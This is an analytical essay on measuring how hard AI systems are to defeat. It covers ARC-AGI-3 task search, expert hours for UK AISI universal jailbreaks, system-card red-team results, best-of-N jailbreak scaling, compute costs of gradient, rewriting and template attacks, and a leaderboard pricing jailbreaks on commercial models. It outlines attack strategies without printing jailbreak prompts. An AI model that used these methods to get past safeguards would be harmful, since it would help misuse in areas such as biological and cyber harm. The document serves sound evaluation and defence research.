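A failure found after a short search is good evidence of a gap, because a single valid task is enough to show that one exists. But the failure may come from the test's software rather than the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, takes success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones as a sign that a model relies on surface features. But Sol failed in large part for the simpler reason that it could not remember what it had worked out.

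A long search is harder to interpret. The rate at which designers find tasks that defeat a system is

finds per week = g × h × q

Designers find g × h × q tasks a week that the system fails, where g is the number of ideas they have per week, h is the share of those ideas that pass the checks for being new and easy enough for people, and q is the share of the remaining tasks that the system fails. Only q depends on the system. If designers have ten ideas a week, 30% pass the checks and the system fails 90% of those, they find 2.7 tasks a week. If a year later they find only one every two weeks, q may have fallen from 90% to 17%. But the rate would fall just as much if the system had not improved and the designers now had fewer than two ideas a week.

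Designers can tell these explanations apart by recording every task that passes the checks, including those the system solves, and reporting q directly. This estimate still covers only the tasks the designers think of. KataGo's users would have estimated q at nearly zero, but Wang and colleagues found a way to make it nearly one.

Third, a search may take long because developers have trained the system on earlier finds. Redwood's contractors needed twice as long to fool the retrained classifier, even though its reliability on ordinary text had not measurably changed. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects something similar happened with its first two tests. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning translated numbers into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. A developer can generate millions of similar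 puzzles and train on the solutions, so a hidden puzzle is no longer really new to the model.

People can also build their knowledge of the tests into the software around a model. Researchers at Duke University developed software for three of the ARC-AGI-3 games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game in the wider public set but stayed at 0% on another. For this reason, the foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones and does not count public scores as evidence of generality.

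A model with a perfect score on hidden tasks can still fail on other tasks. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set is possible only if the model finishes every level of all 55 games. By the three-over-n rule, it could still fail on about 5% of games of the same kind. The designers also made those games before Astra existed. Chollet's criterion is whether people can make new tasks that defeat the current system, and they may be better at making them after studying how it plays.

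### Which tasks count, and the human baseline

Without a rule for which tasks count, search effort can be almost anything. An evaluator could defeat every system within seconds by asking it to guess a secret password, but people would fail too. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has detailed rules. Its games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that solves both is no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. A player who moves at random should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. These rules make results easier to compare, but closing the gap on wordless games would not show that it had closed for conversation or physical work.

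The human baseline also affects the measured effort. In Adversarial NLI, checkers confirmed 62% of the workers' successes in the first round and only 49% in the second. Without this check, the second round would have appeared to need six statements per failure instead of twelve. Checking becomes more important as a model improves, because a growing share of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the questions.

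Evaluators also have to decide how easy a task must be for people. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for the test if at least two finished every level. For many games, six or more people did so, but a game that only two people in ten can finish is not easy in the usual sense. If the rule had required eight out of ten, designers would have needed more candidates to find each acceptable game, and a system could have seemed more general without having changed.

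The comparison between people and machines depends on which resource the evaluator counts. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of moves. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of moves the AI makes, the AI's score for the level is (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Astra has overtaken people by this measure, since it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But it was more expensive than people. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the people in the foundation's study received about $13 to $16 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

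## Expert hours to break released AI models

Testers of safeguards look for ways to make an AI system do things it can do but should refuse. The best-known timings of this work come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose experts attack companies' models with the companies' cooperation. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours to get past the second's. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

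In both tests the expert was looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of malicious requests. The institute also expects the jailbroken model's answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak isn't comparable with the time needed to get a single forbidden answer. If a harmful project takes a hundred exchanges with a model, and each needs its own jailbreak that takes 10 minutes to find, the jailbreaks take about 17 hours in total. A universal jailbreak found in 7 hours would cover all hundred exchanges.

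### What the two tests had in common

The two tests had the same goal, covered the same category of misuse and used the institute's own experts. The two attacks worked about equally well. But on the first system the expert only had to find and apply an attack that was already public, while on the second the expert had to develop a new one.

The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time spent inventing the public attack. If that took an outsider 20 hours, the first system took more human effort in total to break than the second. The comparison still suggests that the second system resisted the public attacks the expert knew about, since otherwise the expert would have had no reason to invent a new one. Someone who can only copy published attacks could have broken the first system but probably not the second, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar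 attack.

A single round of repairs could cause a jump of this size. Jonsson and Olovsson's theory of intrusion separates a standard phase, where attackers use known methods, from an innovative phase, where they invent new ones. The first search ended in the standard phase and the second in the innovative phase. Suppose experts always need 10 minutes if a known attack works and 7 hours on average if they have to invent one. A developer who blocks every known attack raises the time from 10 minutes to 7 hours without making new attacks any harder to invent.

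### Categories, companies and open weights

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, compared several other systems by hours in a talk, but called hours "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. That 30-fold difference is almost as large as the one between the two systems released six months apart. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

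Developers choose where to put their strongest defences. Some run extra monitoring models that look only for particular kinds of misuse, so other kinds meet fewer obstacles. UK AISI adds that categories with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. A single reported time to break a model could therefore be 10 minutes or 5 hours, depending on which category the evaluator chose.

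Models with *open weights*, whose parameters anyone can download, are much quicker to break than well-defended closed ones, by a factor of 15 according to the summary published with Davies's talk. Attackers can remove the model's training to refuse with little effort and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies that other people already have. Open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from companies with weaker defences.

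More capable models are not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies describes the trend as slightly positive. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret messages that a weaker monitoring model can't.

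Davies contrasts this weak trend with the 40-fold change in hours and credits the change to companies' investment in safeguards. That explanation is plausible, but the two results are in different units. The competition measured success rates, and a large change in effort can look small on that scale. If an attack's chance of success falls from 4% to 0.1% per attempt, the average number of attempts needed rises 40-fold, but a robustness score based on the success rate rises only from 96% to 99.9%. So the R² doesn't show how closely capability is related to the hours an expert needs.

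### Timings and system cards in 2026

In 2026 most of the new results appeared in *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

| System | Published | Type of misuse | Result of expert testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | December 2025 | Biological | Broken in 10 minutes with a public attack |
| Unnamed system released six months later | December 2025 | Biological | Broken in over 7 hours with a new attack |
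| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Cyber | Broken in 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Cyber | Broken in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Several, including cyber | Four private teams found no qualifying jailbreak; hours not given |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. The 6 hours therefore apply to the safeguards before these updates, and nobody has published a time for the final version.

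OpenAI and the institute went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. These rounds are close to what a reliability growth model needs, but OpenAI did not publish how many there were or how long each took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the searches were getting longer. Saying that jailbreaks were "often" found within hours also leaves out the slower searches, which would raise the average most.

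OpenAI also estimates that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Experts could still break Sol's safeguards within hours. A filter can block far more of the ordinary traffic that looks dangerous without adding much to the time a skilled attacker needs, because how often a system fails in everyday use does not determine how much effort it takes to find a failure deliberately.

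OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most favourable result, in which four private teams found no jailbreak, but it doesn't state how many hours they spent. Because the observation is censored, it can only give a lower limit on the average time to find a jailbreak. Under the constant-hazard model, that limit is 133 hours with 95% confidence if each team spent 100 hours, but only 13 hours if each spent 10.

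The result also depends on what counted as a jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, private testers had to get forbidden output on several examples before OpenAI tried the attack on longer tasks. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked, then how much it weakened the model's abilities. Fewer jailbreaks qualify under a stricter rule, even if the safeguards stay the same. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help developing software exploits, and the company then added measures against them.

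UK AISI published its latest cyber tests, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on 1 December. They measured what the models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off, so they do not extend the series.

### What the testers could see

Testers often have help that a real attacker would not. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's tests of biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025. The testers received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy guidance. They could also read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. For GPT-5.6, the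 testers could again read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and see immediately how the filters had classified each message.

The same expert would need longer without this access. The bans alone could make a large difference. Towards the end of the 2025 tests, developing a universal jailbreak set off many moderation flags. If developing one sets off 300 flags and OpenAI bans an account after 10, an outside attacker would need 30 accounts, and the expert's hours don't include the effort of getting them.

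The hours also leave out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team sending thousands of automated prompts to one model until it complied. As in the Chalmers experiment, a few hours of human work can include a very large automated search. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so its experts may now achieve more in an hour than they did in 2025.

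### How little one search can show

Even if the institute had held everything else constant, a single search on each system would leave a great deal of uncertainty. Under the constant-hazard model, the chance that a search ends within x times its mean m is 1 − exp(−x). This is 2.5% when x is 0.0253 and 97.5% when x is 3.69, so 95% of searches take between 0.0253m and 3.69m. For a search that ended at 7 hours, the 95% interval for the mean is therefore

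7/3.69 ≤ m ≤ 7/0.0253

or about 1.9 to 277 hours. The 6-hour search on GPT-5.5 gives an interval of 1.6 to 237 hours. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the times provide no evidence that either system was harder to break.

The uncertainty in a ratio is larger because both times vary. If two systems have the same mean, the chance that the second search takes no more than x times as long as the first is

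x/(1 + x)

This reaches 97.5% when x is 39, so the true ratio of the means could be up to 39 times smaller or larger than the observed ratio. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the interval runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the second search would still have taken at least 42 times as long as the first in one comparison out of 43. The result is some evidence that the second system was harder to break, but the size of the difference is almost completely unknown.

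If applying a known attack takes about 10 minutes every time, only the length of the longer search is uncertain, and the interval for the ratio is about 11 to 1,700. This strengthens the evidence for a difference, but the ratio now compares the time to apply an old attack with the time to invent a new one.

The smaller differences that Davies reported are even less certain if each figure comes from one search. A 30-fold difference between categories then has an interval of 0.8 to 1,200, and a 10-fold difference between companies has an interval of 0.3 to 390. Both intervals include 1, which means no difference. The knowledge that developers built extra defences for some categories is stronger evidence for these differences than the timings are.

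Having independent teams repeat the searches would quickly reduce the uncertainty. The table shows the 95% intervals, assuming that several teams attack each system, that they average 7 hours on the harder one, and that this is 42 times their average on the easier one.

| Teams per system | Interval for the mean, in hours | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 277 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 3 | 2.9 to 34 | 7.2 to 240 |
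| 5 | 3.4 to 22 | 11 to 160 |
| 10 | 4.1 to 15 | 17 to 100 |
| 20 | 4.7 to 11 | 22 to 79 |

Three teams on each system would be enough to establish a large difference, but smaller differences need many more. If the average times differ by a factor of two, it takes about 17 teams on each system for the interval for their ratio to exclude 1.

The intervals would also be narrower if search times varied less than a constant hazard implies. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes five successive steps, each with the same constant hazard. A slow step will often be offset by a fast one. A single 7-hour search then gives the same interval as five teams in the table, 3.4 to 22 hours, and a single pair of searches gives an interval of 11 to 160 for the ratio. But one search time isn't enough to determine how many steps there were, so the extra precision comes entirely from assuming five. If experts differ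 widely in skill, search times may vary more than a constant hazard implies, and the intervals in the table will be too narrow.

### Why hours on successive models are not independent

The calculations so far treat each search as an independent random trial. In practice, what the experts found on earlier models shortens or lengthens their search on the next one.

Experience makes testers faster. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that its private red teams have worked on many launches, so they don't start from scratch with each new model. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's attackers responded with more sophisticated systems. If a team became twice as fast between 2025 and 2026, a search that took it 6 hours in 2026 would have taken 12 hours in 2025. Safeguards could therefore have improved even if the measured times stayed the same.

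Developers also learn from earlier searches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes *regression testing*, in which the company checks that jailbreaks found in previous tests remain blocked. Returning testers' old attacks therefore fail on a new model, and their next search takes longer because the developer has seen their methods. An attacker with different methods might not face the same delay.

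A model's refusal rate can depend strongly on which model the attacks were designed for, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show. One test used a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to break earlier GPT models. Without the production filters, Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. OpenAI notes that this design makes low scores for the older models expected. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt during a conversation. The improvement therefore seems real, but the gap between 5.8% and 97.3% exaggerates it.

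Experts also decide when to stop searching, which can change the result. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but after more work it combined them with another kind of attack and could take over the agent's session about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first judgement, its search would have counted as finding nothing usable. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the team's report.

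When searches have a deadline, as with Li and colleagues' half-hour limit, leaving out the unsuccessful ones makes published times too short. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its published times are less likely to have this problem than those of teams that sometimes give up.

Finally, evaluators choose what to test and which results to publish. UK AISI presents its two systems as an example and warns that progress can seem rapid or very muted depending on the systems and categories measured. Choosing the most striking of several comparisons would weaken the statistical evidence considerably. With ten independent pairs of equally strong systems, there is a 21% chance that in at least one pair the later system takes 42 times as long to break as the earlier one, compared with 2.3% for a single pair chosen in advance.

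Sharing methods also makes additional teams less useful. Suppose the logarithms of the teams' search times have a correlation of 0.5 because the teams learned the same techniques. For estimating a typical search time, five such teams are worth

5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7

independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. A company that hires four red teams with the same training may therefore learn little more than it would from one or two.

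An evaluator could separate the effect of better safeguards from that of better attackers by having the same teams attack both the old and the new model in random order, as Redwood did with its classifiers. The teams should have the same access and the same rule for success on both models. Their members should not have worked on either model before, because a team that already knows a jailbreak for the old one would find it again in minutes. If the average search took 7 hours, twenty teams would need about 140 hours per model. That would be feasible, since OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards in 2025, but finding twenty expert teams that have not learned from one another would be much harder.

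## Computation and money spent by automated attackers

Using automated attackers avoids some of the problems of timing human experts. Researchers can run the same program on two models under the same conditions, without it improving with practice in between, and add up the attempts, arithmetic operations or dollars it used on each. It is less clear how far these totals apply to attackers who use other methods.

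### Success over many attempts

The simplest automated attack sends the same request repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attack has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. A model that looks safe after one attempt may therefore offer little protection against an automated attacker.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that simply repeating a request works nearly as well as much more elaborate attacks. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, allowing about 50 attempts at each request. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests and most of the others on fewer than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 published requests to the same model 50 times each, without a jailbreak but at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Different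 judges scored the two results, and many of the requests were not really harmful. Still, anyone who reports a new attack at 50 attempts ought to show that it beats 50 repetitions.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured how success grows when a program keeps trying randomly altered versions of each request. If S is the share of requests broken within N attempts, the results roughly follow a *power law*:

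−ln S = aN^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. If a program succeeds on 20% of requests within 10 attempts and 50% within 1,000, −ln S falls from 1.61 to 0.69, or by about a third with each tenfold increase in attempts. Extending the curve gives 63% at 10,000 attempts and 74% at 100,000. Further gains take more and more attempts, but the curve keeps rising toward 100%.

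If each attempt at a single request has the same chance p of success, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, rather than as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the power law comes from averaging over requests with very different values of p. On 159 harmful requests, leading models had a long tail of requests with a tiny chance of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, and its success rate did not follow a power law.

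Researchers often describe the spread of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It gives

S = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

where B is a standard function called the beta function. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With an α of 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve it.

The spread of success rates across requests matters as much as the average when comparing attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which predicts success at large N from a small number of attempts, reports that the ranking of two attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose success rates follow a beta distribution across requests, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4 for one method and α = 1 and β = 9 for another. The first method breaks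 20% of requests on the first attempt, and the second breaks 10%. By the fourth attempt the second method is slightly ahead, and after 100 it has broken 92% of requests, compared with 50% for the first.

### Forecasts from small samples

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* used its power law to forecast success from a tenth of the attempts. The curve fitted many models and kinds of input well, but success against GPT-4o seemed to grow slightly faster than the curve when the number of attempts was large. Later forecasts using the beta distribution also extrapolated about tenfold, from a hundred attempts to a thousand.

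These forecasts depend most on the requests that the sample has the least information about. A request that has survived 100 attempts could have no chance of breaking, or it could have a 3% chance per attempt and almost certainly break within a thousand. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) ran into this problem when extending its results beyond 100 attempts. A large share of its requests had never broken, so it added a group with zero chance of breaking to the beta distribution. The fit was still poor, because some of the remaining requests broke nearly every time and others very rarely.

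*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that growth becomes exponential after enough attempts, and *Escaping Alignment* suggests this happens because test sets are small. If the hardest request in a set of 100 succeeds once in 5,000 attempts on average and the others succeed much sooner, it will eventually be almost the only one left, and the curve for the whole set will then follow that one request. A larger set would probably contain harder requests and keep to the power law for longer. A forecast can therefore be accurate for a test set but wrong for the wider range of requests an attacker might make.

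### Computation needed to break half of the requests

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing different attacks, because one attempt can take a hundred times as much computation as another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead compare attacks using *risk-compute curves*. Each curve plots the share of requests broken against the average number of arithmetic operations used per request, for each budget of up to ten queries per request. The *compute to 50% risk* is the average computation per request at the smallest budget at which the attack breaks at least half of the requests. It includes the computation spent on requests that did not break, which the average time of successful attacks leaves out.

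They estimate the operations needed to run a model on a piece of text as

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Calculating gradients takes about twice as much again. Each step of the template attack includes the target's answer and a judge's reading of it. The rewriting attack adds a second language model, which writes the next attempt. A step of the gradient attack tests many candidate changes, which takes about as much computation as running the target 131 times.

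This accounting helps explain why the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the larger of two Qwen2.5 models. With a 100-token prompt, one step takes about 13 trillion operations on the model with half a billion parameters and 183 trillion on the one with seven billion. The reported totals of 20 trillion and 400 trillion operations therefore correspond to about one and a half steps on the smaller model and a little over two on the larger. Most of the larger model's apparent gain in robustness comes from the extra computation each step requires.

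The measured computation includes the judge, which is not part of the target. By the formula, a judge with eight billion parameters uses 32 trillion operations to read 2,000 tokens, the typical length that Ehghaghi and colleagues give. Yet they report only 8.2 trillion for the whole template attack on the smallest model. Their totals fit better if the judge read about 500 tokens. Even then, the judge would account for nearly all of the 8.2 trillion, because the small model's answer takes about 0.25 trillion. A human attacker who reads the answers would avoid this computation.

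The main results include four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, taken from successive stages of its training. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in trillions of operations.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack | Requests broken by templates in ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 | 50% |
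| After training on preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 | 90% |

The four versions ranked in the same order under all three attacks, although the last two were too close to separate under the gradient attack. An intermediate version was the hardest to break, and the template attack needed only half as much computation to break the final version. A developer who measured only the finished model would not have known that later training had weakened its safeguards.

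Results marked "not reached" can differ greatly. Within ten queries, the rewriting attack broke 42% of requests on the intermediate version, compared with 31% for the gradient attack, and used far less computation. Both attacks used little computation in absolute terms. A gradient run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request.

### When attacks disagree about which model is stronger

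Tulu 3's order was consistent, but the earlier comparison of Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version gave different results depending on the attack. The success rates after ten queries show how large the difference is.

| Attack | Broken on Qwen3-4B | Broken on the safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the prompts used in safety training, which taught the model to resist attacks written in ordinary language. The gradient attack instead produces strings of characters unlike anything in that training. Within the rewriting attack alone, the original model was harder to break at low budgets, and the safety-trained version was harder to break only above a certain budget.

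An attacker who can choose will use the cheapest attack, which for both models was the template attack. Safety training raised its cost by only 16%. Comparing the lowest cost for each model settles their ranking, but that ranking could change if someone finds a cheaper attack.

The compute an attack needs also depends on the type of harm the attacker wants. For the safety-trained version, the template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk in the hardest categories, which included harassment, as in the easiest, which included cybercrime. Changing the set of requests mattered much less. When Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the study on a second benchmark, the rank correlation with the first was at least 0.91 on every measure.

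An attacker can also save computation by preparing attacks on a smaller model than the target. Gradient attacks prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times as large. Their success rate soon levelled off and stayed well below 50%, but each step took only the computation needed for the small model.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives dollar prices for attacks on leading commercial models. The researchers work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, which published the results in July 2026.

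The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. None of the combinations change in response to the model's answers.

The team tested the combinations on a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were more general but had an obvious harmful purpose. Running every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 trials per model, so the team tested in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Timm and colleagues call a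 combination a universal jailbreak if it passes all three stages in at least one domain.

| Model | Jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

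The spending figures are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies that the search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok, but the cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times higher on Gemini. Part of that difference in cost per jailbreak comes from what the companies charge and how many tokens their models use. A company that doubled its prices would appear twice as secure on this measure without changing its safeguards.

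FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain tested. The technical report does not support this claim, because a combination counted if it passed in one domain, and no random combination passed in biology on any of the four models.

The automated judge's errors may partly explain the biology result. Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes (33% in biology and 11% in cyber). At those rates, a combination that works on 90% of requests would score about 80% in cyber, which passes, and about 60% in biology, which doesn't. The error rates may be lower for the strongest combinations, since the judge passed ten of the expert's biology combinations on an older model, Grok 4.3. But the judge's errors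 make these tests weaker evidence that biological safeguards were better than cyber ones.

A model can also do well on the leaderboard by blocking too much, because all 360 requests are harmful. When the team sent them without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every one before the model could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most of the biological and cyber requests but few of the others, and the model itself refused nearly all the rest.

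### From an empty search to $14,200

Spending per jailbreak is not what a typical attacker would pay, since an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for somebody who goes through the combinations in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The survivors face a test of 103 requests in total, which is enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with conventional error rates. The expected cost is

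c × (8 + 95s) × (V/W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a combination passes the first test, and V is the number of combinations. W is the sum of the combinations' chances of passing both tests, or roughly the number that work, so V/W is the average number an attacker has to try. D corrects for near-duplicates. If an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the first test, 50 out of 1,000 work and D is 2, the expected cost is $35.

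To calculate D, the team measures the overlap between two combinations by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either. Suppose ten jailbreaks are equally good and every pair has an overlap of one half. Adding up the overlaps of each jailbreak with itself and the other nine gives 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.5, or 55, so the effective number of jailbreaks is

10²/55 = 1.8

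and D is 10/1.8, or 5.5. If the ten had nothing in common, D would be 1, and if they were identical, it would be 10.

Multiplying the cost by D is questionable. If 63 of 1,000 combinations work, an attacker who tries them at random finds the first after about 16 tries on average, whether or not the 63 resemble one another. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all 63 with one repair if they are alike. Including D makes the result more a general index of the model's exposure than an estimate of what this attacker would spend.

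By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102–$206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307–$581 on Gemini, excluding biology. Without the short first test, the estimates rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. Gemini cost more to break than Grok under every setting Timm and colleagues tried. The ranking of domains by cost is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by spending per jailbreak, at $24, but the most expensive of its four priced domains by the second method.

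When no combination works, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, following the three-over-n rule. If a search of 1,000 combinations finds none that work, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 do, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 to find one. They calculate a lower limit on the cost of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain.

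The $14,200 figure looks too high for the attacker they describe. It is the same with or without the short first test, which the formula allows only if nearly every combination goes on to the full 103 requests. In that case, 333 combinations take about 34,300 requests, at 41 cents each. But on a model that resists almost everything, nearly every combination would fail the first test after 8 requests. The 333 combinations would then take about 2,700 requests and cost about $1,100.

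The limit also applies to the average cost, so some lucky attackers will spend less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations work, one attacker in twenty will find one within the first 17 tries. FAR.AI's announcement also compares an average from one method ($58) with a lower limit from another ($14,200). Grok and Gemini were clearly weaker than the other two models in these tests, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the claim of "more than a hundredfold" suggests.

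### The effect of expertise

The expert's choices raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok (a factor of 12) and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini (a factor of 26). To find one, an attacker who picked at random would need an average of about 16 tries on Grok and 56 on Gemini, while one with the expert's list would need about 1.3 and 2.2.

Both kinds of attacker broke Grok more easily than Gemini, but the ratio of the two models' attack success rates fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Some narrowing was inevitable, because a success rate of 6.3% can't rise 26-fold without exceeding 100%. The ranking is more reliable than the ratio, as it was in Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for the Qwen2.5 models.

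The expert's and the program's searches also found similar weaknesses in each model. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the two searches' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert and the program used the same building blocks, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated attacks would be. After ten queries, both of Ehghaghi and colleagues' text-based attacks had succeeded on fewer requests against the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B than against the original, while the gradient attack, which works very differently, had succeeded on more.

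The expert's failure to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than the program's. If expertise helps as much on those models as it did on Grok and Gemini, testing 500 combinations chosen by an expert is equivalent to testing about 6,000 to 13,000 random ones. A developer who wants a tighter limit on the chance of a jailbreak may do better to hire another expert than to run a longer random search.

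### Other attackers and newer models

The choice of attacking program can change the measured effort even when the target stays the same. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran language models 400 times against one vulnerable software system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, so an evaluator using GPT-4o-mini would find the target about 1.5 times as hard to break as one using Gemini Flash-Lite. All the attackers took about the same time to first succeed, around 30 seconds. GPT-4o-mini followed a different path in 98 of its 100 runs, which makes it the better choice for finding many weaknesses. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each pair of attacker and target.

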